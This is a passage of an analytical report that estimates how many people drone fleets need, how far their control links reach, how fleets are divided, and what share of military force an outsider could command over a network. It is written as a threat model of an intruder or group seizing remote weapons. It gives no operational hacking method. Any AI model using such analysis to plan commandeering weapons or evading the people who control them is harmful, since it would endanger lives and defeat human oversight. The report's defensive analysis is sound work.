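| Sensor operators | 14 |
| Signals intelligence | 12 |
| Mission coordination | 10 |
| **Total** | **212** |

The table has four more pilots and four more sensor operators than Norton's figure, evidently because it includes the launch-and-recovery crew. Taking off and landing by satellite could remove those eight people, about 4 percent of the total. It would also remove some ground equipment and the people who look after it, but most of the maintainers would still be needed there.

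Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* gives a lower figure of about 170 people for each Predator or Reaper patrol. That figure dates from when the Air Force still flew the Predator, and it may leave out some leadership and support posts. At 170 to 212 people each, the 56 patrols the Air Force could provide in May 2026 would take about 9,500 to 11,900 people. Both staffing estimates are old, so the real number may be different.

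An intruder could do without many of these people. The analysts make the drone more useful, but a Reaper can fly and fire without them. In one year they processed nearly 400,000 hours of video, or the equivalent of about 46 cameras running day and night, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Don’t Fear the Reaper*. An intruder would still need maintainers and weapons loaders for the Reaper to fly and fire. At Balad in Iraq, 64 people maintained the Predators, including specialists in electronics, weapons and communications, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Behind the Scenes With Predator*.

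In 2016, the technology chief of the drone maker Aurora Flight Sciences told Air & Space Forces Magazine that "unmanned systems take more people to operate than manned systems". The comparison makes the Reaper look a little worse than it should because it ignores time spent overhead. Norton notes that an AC-130H gunship has a crew of 14, but keeping one overhead for 24 hours would take several crews and several aircraft.

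The Air Force has struggled to find enough people even to crew its attack drones. *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, found that in September 2019 the service had 1,320 active-duty pilots for 1,652 authorised posts, a shortage of 20 percent. It had 919 sensor operators for 1,277 posts, a shortage of 28 percent.

### If the ground crews stopped working

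The 56 patrols need about 67 Reapers in the air at any moment. If every ground crew stopped working at once, these aircraft could fly only until their fuel ran out. If each can stay up for 24 hours and take-offs are spread evenly through the day, the number still flying after *t* hours would be 67 × (1 − *t*/24). That gives about 50 aircraft after six hours, 33 after twelve, 11 after twenty and none after 24.

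A fully armed Reaper can fly for only about 14 hours, so if the whole fleet were loaded that way, those already in the air would have an average of seven hours of flight left. Some aircraft on the ground would already be fuelled and armed, but a maintainer would have to start them. A group that wanted to keep using the fleet would therefore need help from people at each airfield within a day.

Some of those people are civilians. Norton found that contractors did much of the maintenance at overseas bases and flew some of the take-offs and landings. Contractors might respond differently from soldiers to an unlawful order, and they could also stop coming to work.

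The Air Force has tried to make Reapers less dependent on prepared bases. In one operation in Southwest Asia, a Reaper refueled on the ground from an HC-130J transport aircraft and took off again while a crew in Florida controlled it by satellite, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. This avoided moving a lot of equipment, but the HC-130J had its own crew, who could have refused to bring the fuel.

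Many patrols are also far from the country that owns the aircraft. At 300 kilometres an hour, a Reaper could travel about 7,200 kilometres in 24 hours, but Washington is more than 10,000 kilometres from the Persian Gulf. Someone who took over a Reaper there could attack people in the region but couldn't fly it back to the United States.

### FPV teams and one-way attack units

A typical Ukrainian FPV team has two to four people. One flies the drone, and another navigates using a map and video from a reconnaissance drone. Someone also has to prepare the drones and attach the explosives, usually shortly before launch. This job is hard to do remotely, and without its explosive an FPV drone can do little more than film.

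LSE IDEAS (2026), a foreign-policy centre at the London School of Economics, estimates that the pilot's skill, experience and adaptability determine up to 80 percent of a mission's success. The exact figure is hard to verify, but it fits Steckler's finding that most FPV drones are only as effective as their pilots. An intruder would need similar skill, or software that could replace it.

Drones that can finish an attack after losing their link still need a pilot, because the pilot normally chooses the target first. The same is true of swarms, in which several drones coordinate their movements, according to Steckler's Carnegie paper of August 2026. In January 2026, the head of a Ukrainian company that makes drone guidance systems called the state of swarming "overstated". That June, Ukraine used drones that locked on and struck by themselves, which suggests that "pilot" is becoming too strong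 a word for some of the people involved, though they still have to prepare and launch the drone.

A one-way attack drone can fly without a pilot, but it needs a launch team. The NPR report *Inside a secretive Ukrainian team launching deep drone strikes at Russia* (Michigan Public, 2026) describes a unit working in a field at night. The soldiers unloaded the drones from a truck and hammered launch pads into the ground. One checked flight plans on a laptop, and others used a motorcycle engine to bring each drone to take-off speed. They launched at least ten in about two hours, then left quickly because Russian forces were looking for them. Preparing a launch used to take half a day.

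Shorter-range drones need much the same work. Arab News' *On the ground with Ukraine’s drone forces targeting Russia’s battlefield rear* (2026) describes soldiers who took drones out of crates, assembled them, programmed a target into each and fired them from a slingshot. One soldier started the propellers with an electric screwdriver.

### How large are the drone forces?

Russia had about 114,000 people working with uncrewed systems in early May 2026, up from 86,000 at New Year, according to Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces. He warned that some of the figures may be false or inflated (Buderatskyi and Protz, 2026, *Russia plans to expand UAV units to a force of 168,000 troops*). Ukraine's then commander-in-chief gave similar figures of 101,000 in April and a planned 165,500 by the end of the year (Balachuk, 2026, *Russia plans to increase its unmanned systems forces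 to 165,000 personnel*). The two men probably relied on the same intelligence, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

If the May figure is right, about 9 percent of Russia's active troops work with drones. Russia planned to make about 7.3 million FPV drones this year, or 64 for each of those 114,000 troops. That is little more than one a week per person, so Russia's drones still need many people to operate them.

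Ukraine's separate drone branch is much smaller. It makes up 2.5 percent of the armed forces, and Brovdi wants to raise this to 5 percent (Harmash and Karazy 2026, *Exclusive-Ukraine’s drone commander wants to cut Crimea off from Russia*). In late 2025, the share was 2 percent (President of Ukraine, *Development of the Unmanned Systems Forces and Domestic Drone Production*). If Ukraine has 700,000 to 900,000 troops, the branch now has about 18,000 to 22,000.

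Many more Ukrainians fly drones in ordinary brigades. By its own data, the branch caused about a third of Russian losses over the year to June. But President Zelensky said that drones of all kinds caused about 96 percent of Russian casualties in March, according to Euromaidan Press' *Second drone brigade in two months* (2026). Crews outside the branch must therefore cause most of the rest. If they cause as many losses per person as the branch does, Ukraine has roughly 50,000 to 65,000 people in drone units. The estimate is rough because the two percentages cover different periods and Ukraine has an interest in reporting high numbers.

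The branch also employs many people who don't fly. Its two newest brigades are recruiting analysts, accountants and psychological-support officers as well as pilots. In about 100 days in 2025, the branch flew more than 402,000 sorties, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drone forces aim to reach 5% of total military*. That is about 4,000 sorties a day, so the branch probably had around four members for each daily sortie.

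These numbers show that remote weapons need a lot of people. But if 2.5 percent of an army really causes a third of the enemy's losses, the average member of the drone branch causes far more losses than the average soldier. A state would then need fewer people to cooperate to use the same amount of force.

### How far each link reaches

The radio signals that carry drone video travel roughly in straight lines, so the curve of the Earth limits their reach. The maximum distance in kilometres is about 4.1 × (√*a* + √*b*), where *a* and *b* are the heights of the drone and the antenna in metres. With a 10-metre antenna, a drone at 5,000 metres can stay in contact up to about 300 kilometres away. An FPV drone can stay in contact up to about 40 kilometres away at a height of 50 metres, but only about 20 kilometres away at 5 metres. Hills, trees, weak transmitters and jamming usually make the real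 distance shorter.

| Link | Usual reach | Can an outsider send commands in flight? | Who has to be nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Anywhere the satellites cover | Yes, with access to the control network | Launch and maintenance crew |
| Line-of-sight radio | A few kilometres for many FPV drones, about 300 for high-flying aircraft | Only if the control station is on a wider network | Usually the pilot, or a relay |
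| Mesh network | As far as the chain of relays extends | If one of the relays connects to a wider network | Someone to launch the drones and place relays |
| Fibre-optic cable | Usually 10–20 km, sometimes 40 or more | Only if the pilot's equipment is on a wider network | Usually the pilot |
| Preset route | The drone's full range, up to 1,900 km for one Ukrainian type | No | Launch crew |

In a mesh network, each radio passes on messages for the others, so a drone can stay in contact beyond the range of its pilot's antenna. Ukrainian specialists reported in 2025 that Russia had fitted some of its Shahed-type drones with mesh radios. The network can carry video back to an operator and sometimes lets the operator change the target, but it may break if enough of the drones crash or are shot down.

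Most small military drones have no satellite link. In 2016, about 92 percent of the US Army's drones were in the smallest class, which could not communicate by satellite, according to Norton. The Army expected drones used by battalions and smaller units to fly less than 25 kilometres, brigade drones up to 125 kilometres, and division drones 200 kilometres or more. The proportions have probably changed, but satellite equipment still adds weight, cost and power use, which matter more on a drone that will fly only once.

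Fibre-optic cable has become popular because it resists jamming and lets a pilot fly a drone low behind a hill without losing the video. Some teams put the antenna or the end of the cable a few hundred metres from the pilot because the enemy tries to find and kill pilots, but this doesn't connect the drone to an outside network.

Satellite links have another weakness for anyone who wants to use them without permission, because the satellites' owner can deny them service. In 2022, SpaceX refused a Ukrainian request to turn on its Starlink service near Crimea for an attack by explosive boats. Russia is developing its own alternatives to satellite communications, according to Brovdi, quoted by the Ukrainian news site Glavnoe. A state that owns its satellites doesn't need a company's consent, but its technicians could still cut off a drone that had fallen into the wrong hands.

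### What divides a fleet

An intruder who took over one Reaper's control station would not gain control of the other Reapers. A station normally flies one aircraft at a time, and the two need matching encryption keys. Encryption hides the video from eavesdroppers and lets the aircraft reject commands that don't come from an authorised station. Technicians load new keys regularly, so a stolen key may soon be useless.

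The fleet is further divided into squadrons. According to Norton, a regular Reaper squadron was set up to support five patrols and a reserve squadron three. An intruder who fully controlled one regular squadron's stations would therefore have five of the 56 patrols, or about 9 percent of the aircraft on patrol.

Different types of drone often can't use each other's equipment. A Reaper station can't fly a Turkish TB2, and neither can control an FPV drone. Ukraine's drone branch had used more than 170 different uncrewed systems by November 2024, according to the encyclopedia entry *Unmanned Systems Forces (Ukraine)*, which cites the Center for Strategic and International Studies. This variety makes it harder to train pilots and order spare parts, but someone who learned to break into one system might also have to start again with the next.

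Shared parts and services reduce this protection. Several types of drone may use the same satellite service or radio module, or get updates from the same company, and an intruder might reach many of them through what they share. We can't tell from public information how common this sharing is, because armies don't publish how their networks are connected.

Russia is trying to centralise its drone forces. It formally established a drone branch in November 2025, partly to bring command and supply together, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026). Analysts have identified eight brigades, most of which answer to different military districts. LB.ua's *Війна безпілотних систем* (2026), by an expert at a Ukrainian defence think tank, says the new branch has a single digital network. Such a network could let commanders share video and assign targets without letting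 them fly each drone. It would be much more dangerous to Russia if it also carried flight commands.

### What auditors have found

The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2018 that Pentagon tests routinely found "mission-critical cyber vulnerabilities" in weapons under development (Security Today, *DOD Weapon Systems Vulnerable to Cyber Threats, GAO Reports*, 2018). In one case, two testers got into a weapon system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Some programme officials still believed their weapons were secure and dismissed some of the results as unrealistic.

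This is the strongest public evidence that outsiders could take command of a weapon. But GAO didn't name the weapons, so we don't know whether the one the testers controlled was a drone, or what "full control" would have let them do in combat. The testers also had permission to be there, and nobody tried to stop them with force. The findings are eight years old, and some of the problems may have been fixed before the weapons entered service.

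In 2021, after reviewing weapons contracts, GAO recommended that the Army, Navy and Marine Corps give their programmes guidance on writing security requirements into contracts. The Air Force, which has most of the Reapers, already had such guidance. A company may not have to fix a weakness if its contract never required a secure system.

Five years later, the Navy still hadn't fully acted on the advice. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter sent to the defense secretary in July, lists it among 53 recommendations that most urgently need attention. The delay is evidence of slow management, but little evidence of how easily someone could break into a particular ship or drone.

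The Pentagon recorded 12,077 cyber incidents between 2015 and 2021, according to GAO figures cited in Responsible Statecraft's *What happens if the robot army is defeated?* That count covers the department's computers in general, including office systems, not just weapons. The article argues that connecting a weapon to a network creates a way to defeat it remotely. That argument is reasonable for attacks that disable weapons, but much weaker for attacks that turn them against their owners, which require more access and have to keep working for longer.

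### Watching, disabling and commanding

**Watching** is the easiest of the three and has been documented several times. In 2009, American forces found video from their own drones on the laptops of militants in Iraq. The video links were unencrypted, so the militants could receive the video with cheap commercial software. There was no evidence that they could control the aircraft. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden later showed that British and American intelligence had secretly watched video from Israeli drones.

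Many more people can also have access to drones' video than to their controls. Harmash and Karazy report that walls of screens in Brovdi's underground headquarters show live data from across the front, and that his staff archive 10 to 12 terabytes a day. Someone who broke into that system might learn where hundreds of drones were and what their pilots could see, but the pilots would still be flying them by local radio or cable.

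Malware on a control computer is more worrying than an intercepted picture, but it doesn't always reach the flight controls. In 2011, a virus infected computers that supported drone operations at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. The Air Force said the virus was designed to steal login details and that the pilots had remained in control of their aircraft throughout.

**Disabling** is routine in war. Russia and Ukraine jam each other's drones every day, and Steckler reports that some units lower their video quality to make the signal harder to detect. Ukraine also sends false navigation signals that send Russian one-way attack drones off course, and some have ended up in Belarus, but Ukraine cannot reliably aim the drones this way.

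Soldiers also capture drones that crash or land in the wrong place. Militarnyi shows Russian troops with a captured Ukrainian Vampire, a heavy bomber drone. An army can study a captured drone, and sometimes repair it and use it against its former owner. But the army gains only one drone at a time, and its own people have to collect, repair and fly each one.

It is possible to take control of someone else's drone, at least a simple one. Companies sell counter-drone equipment that can take over some commercial drones and land them safely. Military drones with encrypted links should be much harder to take over, though many cheap FPV drones have little protection.

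The best-known disputed case is the RQ-170, an American stealth reconnaissance drone that came down in Iran almost intact in December 2011. Iran said its forces had taken control of it electronically, while American officials blamed a malfunction. Neither side has published enough evidence to settle the question. Even if Iran did take control of the drone, it gained only one unarmed aircraft, which it copied over several years.

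There seems to be no public case of an outsider taking over a large armed drone and firing its weapons. Governments might keep such a case secret, and the GAO tests suggest that a takeover may be possible. But an intruder would have trouble keeping control unnoticed. The pilot would notice the aircraft no longer responding, and analysts at other bases might see the camera turn towards the wrong target. They could warn the people on the ground and ask technicians to cut the satellite link. A Reaper that loses its link is programmed to fly a preset route, normally back towards an airfield, where its ground crew would be waiting.

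## What share of force is remote, and how does the answer depend on the count?

In 2012, unmanned aircraft made up 41 percent of all American military aircraft, up from 5 percent in 2005, according to Gertler. Most were reconnaissance drones that could be thrown by hand. The types that could carry missiles made up about 1.3 percent of the total. Estimates of the American share for 2026 also depend on what we count, and range from about 1 percent to almost 90 percent.

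### The 2012 count

Gertler took the drone numbers from a Pentagon briefing of December 2010. His table includes:

- 5,346 Ravens, hand-launched drones that weigh about two kilograms
- 916 Wasps, which are about 20 centimetres long
- 364 Shadows, larger reconnaissance drones used mostly by the Army
- 241 Predators, Reapers and Gray Eagles (161, 54 and 26)
- about 600 others

If 7,454 drones were 41 percent of the fleet, the whole fleet had about 18,200 aircraft, of which 10,700 were crewed. Dividing 241 by 18,200 gives 1.3 percent, which is slightly too high for the share of armed drones because the Air Force had modified many but not all of its Predators to carry weapons.

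Gertler's text gives 7,454 drones, but the rows of the table add up to 7,474, a difference too small to matter. There is a more serious inconsistency in how small drones are counted. According to two notes, the inventory leaves them out, but the table lists thousands of them. Leaving them out would cut the uncrewed share from 41 percent to 6 or 7 percent.

The Army announced in February 2024 that it would phase out the Raven, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army's Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*. Removing Ravens from the 2012 count would lower the uncrewed share to about 16 percent but would not reduce the number of weapons, because Ravens are unarmed.

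Unmanned aircraft, not counting small drones, accounted for 8 percent of spending on military aircraft purchases in fiscal year 2011. Spending is a better measure than the number of aircraft because it gives very little weight to a small drone like the Raven. But it gives a lot of weight to the Global Hawk, an unarmed reconnaissance drone that cost $211 million per aircraft, including development.

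### American aircraft and weapons in 2026

The count of crewed American aircraft is fairly reliable. FlightGlobal lists 13,033 military aircraft, nearly all of them crewed. The number of small drones is much less certain. Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll told Reuters in November 2025 that the Army was acquiring about 50,000 drones a year, according to The Jerusalem Post. If units keep each drone for seven months to two years, the Army has about 30,000 to 100,000.

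Records are better for attack drones. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme buys cheap one-way models after competitions called Gauntlets. The first Gauntlet led to orders for about 30,000 drones, as Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*. Units had accepted 12,080 of them by September, according to Halldale's *US Army Drone Supply Outpaces Its Trained Operators*. Later deliveries and other purchases might bring the total to 40,000. The United States also has 290 to 355 large armed drones and sent about 1,300 long-range attack drones to the Middle East this year.

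The crewed side includes about 3,300 fighters, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Composition of the U.S. Military's Fleet of Fighter Aircraft Through 2040*, or 2,444 combat aircraft by the narrower IISS count. The online inventory *Every US Military Aircraft in Service (2026)* also lists 147 bombers. With about 1,000 attack helicopters (a rough estimate), 2,640 tanks and 470 ships, the total is about 6,600 to 7,600 crewed machines.

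That total still leaves out artillery and most armoured vehicles. Tanks made up 22 percent of the heavy ground weapons in Amnesty International USA's old list covering six major powers. If tanks make up the same share in the United States today, the country has about 12,000 heavy ground weapons, and the crewed total rises to about 16,900.

The share depends mostly on whether we count single-use drones. Most American armed machines are uncrewed if we do, but only 2 to 5 percent are if we treat these drones as ammunition, like missiles and shells. Neither count is clearly right. A small attack drone can search for a target and turn back, which a shell can't do, but it can attack only once, while a fighter can fly hundreds of missions.

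An outsider can't reach most of the small attack drones over a network, because a soldier nearby steers them. Harper reports that only 24 percent of the drones in the first Gauntlet flew 10 kilometres. In the second, all 11 models tested at long distance reached 15 kilometres. The large armed drones can use satellite links, so the share of force that can be reached over a network is also about 2 to 5 percent.

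The long-range attack drones could change that result, but it is unclear how many of the 1,300 can receive new commands in flight. If all of them can, and we count them as machines, the network-reachable share would be between 9 and 20 percent. An intruder could use each drone only once, and only after a crew had launched it.

| Measure | Remote part | Whole | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All aircraft | 30,000–100,000 drones | The drones plus 13,033 other aircraft | 70–88% |
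| Armed machines, including single-use drones | 13,600–41,700 | The drones plus 6,600–7,600 crewed machines | 64–86% |
| Armed and network-reachable, excluding single-use drones | 290–355 | The drones plus 6,600–16,900 crewed machines | 2–5% |
| Active-duty personnel | 12,500–34,000 | 1.3 million | 1–3% |
| Money, fiscal year 2026 | $13.4 billion | About $1,060 billion | 1.3% |
| Money, fiscal year 2027 request | $21–42 billion | $1,500 billion | 1.4–2.8% |

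### American personnel and money

The Air Force needs about 9,500 to 11,900 people, including maintainers and analysts, to run its 56 Reaper patrols. Army Gray Eagle companies and other full-time drone units might raise the total to between 12,500 and 22,000, but the number they add is a guess. Counting one part-time operator for each of the 12,080 small attack drones would raise the total to at most 34,000.

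The true number of trained operators is probably lower. Halldale summarises Colonel Gregory Merkl, the Army's Drone Dominance director, as saying that the Army has enough attack drones for every squad but not enough soldiers trained to fly them. In August, the Army was training only about 30 soldiers at a base in Arizona as small-drone specialists (Nieberg, 2026, *The Army's new drone-first soldiers are already graduating from training school*).

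The share is far smaller if we count only the people at the controls of the Air Force's attack drones. In 2019, the service had 2,239 active-duty pilots and sensor operators for them, equal to about 0.2 percent of today's active-duty force across all services.

Drones in storage also do little for an army that has not learned to use them. In an exercise in Germany in April and May 2026, Ukrainian drone operators outperformed the American soldiers they faced. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, discusses the exercise in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the U.S. Army Backing Off on Drones?* and argues that adopting a technology matters more in war than acquiring it. He is probably right about small drones, so calculating the remote share by counting machines makes the American force look more remote than it is in practice.

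The budget figures depend on what the Pentagon counts as "drones". For fiscal year 2026 it requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). The total budget that year was about $1,060 billion, calculated from Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), which reports that the next request, for $1.5 trillion, was 42 percent larger.

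That $75 billion would be 5 percent of the 2027 budget, but much of it would not buy drones. Oliverio breaks down the largest part, $53.6 billion, as follows:

| Purpose | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | 16.9 |
| Counter-drone systems | 14.4 |
| Moving supplies under attack | 13.5 |
| Software that lets machines work together | 4.5 |
| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 |

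Buying uncrewed systems and their software would cost $21.4 billion. Adding personnel, supply and the Air Force's new uncrewed jets would bring the total to about $42 billion, although some of the supply money may go to crewed vehicles. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the $53.6 billion covered "all unmanned efforts", but according to DefenseScoop, the comptroller said at a budget briefing that the uncrewed jets were in a separate $21 billion. The categories are therefore unreliable, and Congress may approve different amounts.

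Counting machines can give a very different result from counting spending because small drones are so cheap. The Pentagon expected to buy about 340,000 of them for $1 billion, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. The same sum would buy about 33 MQ-9Bs at $30 million each.

The Air Force still plans to spend most of its aircraft budget on crewed aircraft. It asked for $996.5 million to buy its first collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that will fly alongside fighters, Defense News reports. This is 3.3 percent of its $30.64 billion request for buying aircraft. That share can't be compared directly with the 8 percent figure for 2011, which covered all the services and many kinds of drone.

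### The world, Ukraine and the police

Ukraine and Russia have so many FPV drones that these make up most of any worldwide count of military aircraft. If the two countries have 1.3 million, drones are about 96 percent of the world's military aircraft. The share would be 93 percent with half as many FPV drones and 98 percent with twice as many, so uncertainty about their number barely affects it.

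Leaving out single-use drones reverses the picture, as it does for the United States. There are perhaps 1,000 to 1,800 armed drones that crews can fly by satellite. The crewed total includes:

- 13,000 to 16,000 combat aircraft
- at least 2,200 attack helicopters
- at least 18,000 tanks

On these figures, the satellite-flown drones are 3 to 5 percent of the world's major armed machines. Adding a rough estimate for other armour and artillery lowers the share to between 1 and 2 percent. The true share is probably towards the lower end, because the tank figure covers only five countries.

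Measured by personnel, the worldwide share is about 1 to 2 percent. Russia's drone forces, Ukraine's drone units and the estimate for the United States add up to roughly 175,000 to 215,000 people, or about 1 percent of the world's 20 million active troops. China and other countries could double that, but there are no good figures for them.

A much larger share of Ukraine's force is remotely operated. FlightGlobal lists only 347 Ukrainian military aircraft, while the country probably has several hundred thousand FPV drones, so more than 99.9 percent of its aircraft are drones. But drone units have perhaps 50,000 to 65,000 of Ukraine's 700,000 to 900,000 troops, or about 6 to 9 percent. Most of the others are infantry, gunners, drivers and support staff.

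The police share is small on every measure. American police have perhaps 10,000 to 20,000 drones and 752,000 officers, so drones make up 1 to 3 percent of the combined number, and almost all are unarmed. If the world's police had 4,000 armed machines, they would have about one for every 5,000 officers. Drones' share of police work is larger. In the Los Angeles trial, for example, they handled 10 percent of calls alone.

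### The Reaper's share of strikes in Iran

The Reaper's importance in the Iran war was out of proportion to its numbers. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, told Congress in May 2026 that no other platform was "even close" to it in the number of strikes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Chief*, but he did not give a figure.

We can still roughly estimate the Reapers' share. All American forces together hit more than 13,000 targets in about 40 days of heavy fighting. At the height of the air war, Reapers flew around a dozen patrols over Iran at a time, which would total about 480 patrol-days if they kept up that pace throughout. Hitting 10 percent of the targets would take just under three strikes per patrol per day. Hitting 30 percent would take about eight, the number of Hellfires one Reaper can carry.

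The lower end is more likely. Besides the Reaper, the Air Force used eight types of fighter and bomber. If its aircraft hit half of the 13,000 targets, the nine types would average about 720 targets each. The Reaper hit far more than any other type, so it may have hit at least twice the average, or 11 percent of all targets. A plausible range for its share is 10 to 25 percent.

Before the war, the Air Force's Reapers made up less than 5 percent of American fighters, bombers and Reapers combined. They did more than their share partly because of the kind of target they attacked. More than 4,000 of the targets were "dynamic", such as missile launchers that appeared during the fighting. A Reaper can wait over an area for hours until a launcher comes out of hiding, while a fighter soon has to refuel.

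Counting strikes also exaggerates the Reaper's contribution in one respect, because a small missile fired at a truck counts the same as a very large bomb dropped on an underground bunker. The Reaper's share of the total weight of explosives would be much smaller.

Representative John Garamendi responded to Wilsbach's praise at the same hearing by complaining that the Air Force's budget "doesn't follow that passion", Defense News reports. He pointed out that the service was asking for far more money for crewed fighters. The Air Force may have good reasons for favouring them, since Reapers would fare worse against stronger air defences. But the exchange illustrates that remote aircraft's share of the budget is a poor guide to their share of strikes.

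### Drones' share of casualties in Ukraine

Drones probably cause 70 to 80 percent of casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Published estimates range from 65 to 96 percent.

| Estimate | Who was hit | Drones' share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian MP Roman Kostenko | Russian soldiers killed in 2024 | 65% | Unspecified statistics |
| Unnamed medical facility near Pokrovsk, 2025 | Ukrainian soldiers and civilians injured | 70%, FPV drones alone | Patients' injuries |
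| Latvian intelligence, January 2026 | Killed and injured on both sides | 70–80% | Not explained |
| Ukraine's armed forces, March 2026 | Russian casualties | 96% | Ukrainian military count |
| Ukrainian official figures, September 2026 | Russian casualties | 71% | Verified drone strikes and the General Staff's total |

The first estimate comes from The Odessa Journal. The second comes from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, which cites a Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert. The Latvian estimate is from AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026), and the March figure is from Al Jazeera's *Russia suffers ‘record’ soldier casualties as Ukraine ups drone production*.

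Drones caused 32,739 of the 46,230 Russian deaths and serious injuries in September, according to *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (Rushton, 2026). This figure is the easiest to check because drone crews record each strike on video in Delta, the military's digital map and reporting system. Brave1, a government body that supports defence technology, verifies the recordings.

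This method has some biases. A drone films what it hits, but an artillery crew firing from 15 kilometres away often can't see the result. Units also earn points for verified hits, as they do for robot missions, so they have a reason to claim as many as possible. Two crews might claim the same wounded soldier. On the other hand, a soldier killed by drone-directed artillery fire would not count as a drone casualty.

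Drones' share of casualties fell from 96 percent in March to 71 percent in September mainly because total casualties, which were 35,351 in March, had risen by September. Drones caused almost 34,000 casualties in March, only slightly more than in September, so the fall in their share probably does not mean that they became less effective.

The two totals may come from different counts. Ukraine's General Staff and defence ministry publish separate loss figures, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s advance in Ukraine slows as casualties per square kilometer rise 3.5-fold*. The General Staff reported an average of about 32,800 casualties a month from February to June, fewer than drones alone supposedly caused in March. If the March total included only casualties confirmed on video, it would have missed many of those caused by other weapons.

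Figures for a longer period give a steadier result. The defence ministry attributed 302,000 Russian casualties between January and 27 October to drones. The General Staff counted 449,404 Russian losses from January to November, including 68,104 in November, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Troop Losses Hit Record 68,104 in November*. This leaves about 381,000 for the first ten months, so drones caused about 80 percent of them. This is close to the Latvian estimate, although the Latvians may have relied partly on Ukrainian data.

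Ukraine's separate drone branch, which has about 2.5 percent of the country's troops, caused a large part of these losses. Its crews hit 50,266 Russian soldiers between September and November, according to Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026). That is 30 percent of the General Staff's total for the three months. Both sets of figures come from the Ukrainian military and would be more convincing with outside confirmation.

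Individual FPV drones achieve much less than one might infer from these totals. Ukraine makes about 700,000 of them a month, and drones of all types cause about 33,000 casualties a month, so more than 20 FPV drones are made for each casualty. Many of the drones hit vehicles or buildings, and many others miss or never arrive. Hundreds of thousands of FPV drones in Ukraine each had a small chance of hitting someone, whereas a small number of Reapers in Iran each made many strikes.

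### Why drones kill more than they control

Unlike killing, which takes a moment, guarding requires people day and night. A government that wants 20 guards on duty at each of 200 buildings needs about 20,000 people, because covering every shift and days off takes about five people per post. All 56 Reaper patrols could watch 56 of the buildings and destroy any of them, but they could not check visitors' identities at the door.

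A count of casualties also misses much of what soldiers do. Commanders send armed drones where they expect to find targets, but a soldier who guards a bridge for a month may never fire a shot. He then adds nothing to the casualty figures, even though the enemy can't cross without fighting him.

Even the casualties that drones cause depend partly on other forces. Russian soldiers expose themselves to drones when they attack positions that Ukrainian infantry hold. If the infantry left, drones would still kill many Russians on the way, but the rest could sometimes take the position and find shelter there.

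The rescue of an American airman in Iran shows a similar division of work, since drones helped keep him alive but could not pick him up. After Iran shot down an F-15E, Reaper drones fired on men who came within three kilometres of its weapons officer and seemed to be a threat, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

Weather also limits drones. On 13 November 2026, Russian forces attacked under fog towards the cities of Kramatorsk and Sloviansk. The Ukrainian drone branch hit 437 Russian soldiers that day, 36 percent fewer than the 688 it hit the day before (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine’s drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*). Fog also makes it harder for infantry to see, but they remain in their trenches and can fight at close range.

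Drones can still control some behaviour by making it too dangerous. Rushton reports that Russia has largely stopped using tanks in assaults because drones can hit them up to 20 kilometres from the front. But drones, like Ukraine's armed boats, are better at keeping others out of an area than at seizing it. Latvian intelligence finds that drones make a breakthrough less likely for either side.

### Which measure suits which question

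| Question | Measure | Best range |
|---|---|---|
| How many military aircraft have nobody aboard? | All aircraft | United States 70–88%; world 93–98% |
| How many troops work with remote weapons? | Personnel | United States 1–3%; Ukraine 6–9%; world 1–2% |
| How much is a government spending on them? | Money | United States 1–3% |
| How much of the killing can they do in a war? | Strikes or casualties | 10–25% of American targets in Iran; 70–80% of casualties in Ukraine |
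| How many major weapons could an outsider command? | Armed and network-reachable machines, excluding single-use drones | United States 2–5%; world 1–5% |
| How much guarding, searching and arresting can they do without people on the spot? | Tasks completed by machines alone | Close to zero |

Strikes and casualties are the main measures for predicting how a war will be fought. For a seizure of power, the last two rows and the actual number of weapons matter more. The United States has 290 to 355 large armed drones in service, or about one for every 4,000 of its 1.3 million active troops, but even ten could do terrible damage.

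The range for network-reachable weapons is the most likely to be wrong, because it leaves out small drones and nobody publishes how many of them have long-distance links. If 1 percent of Ukraine's FPV drones accepted commands by satellite, Ukraine would have about 7,000 such weapons, more than twice the high estimate for large armed drones worldwide.

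## How fast is the remote share growing?

Armies are getting many more small drones every year, but the United States has about as many large military drones as it had in 2012. If current American plans stay on schedule, armed machines that an outsider could command over a network will rise from 2–5 percent of the country's major weapons today to about 6–17 percent in 2032. The rise will probably be slower, because the Pentagon has missed most of its earlier targets for uncrewed weapons.

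### How a share grows

The remote share depends on two growth rates, because the number of crewed machines can change too. If a force has *R* remote machines and *C* crewed ones, the ratio between them after *t* years is:

(*R* ÷ *C*) × ((1 + *g*) ÷ (1 + *c*))^*t*

Here *g* is the yearly growth rate of the remote machines and *c* is the rate for the crewed ones. When both rates are small, the ratio of remote to crewed machines grows by about *g* − *c* a year.

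Suppose a force has 10 remote machines and 90 crewed ones. For the remote machines to make up half, the ratio of remote to crewed machines has to rise ninefold, from 1/9 to 1. If the number of remote machines grows by 30 percent a year and the crewed number stays constant, this takes log 9 ÷ log 1.3, or 8.4 years. If the crewed number also shrinks by 2 percent a year, it takes 7.8 years.

| Remote share today | Years to reach half at 10% growth | At 30% growth | At 60% growth |
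|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 41 | 15 | 8 |
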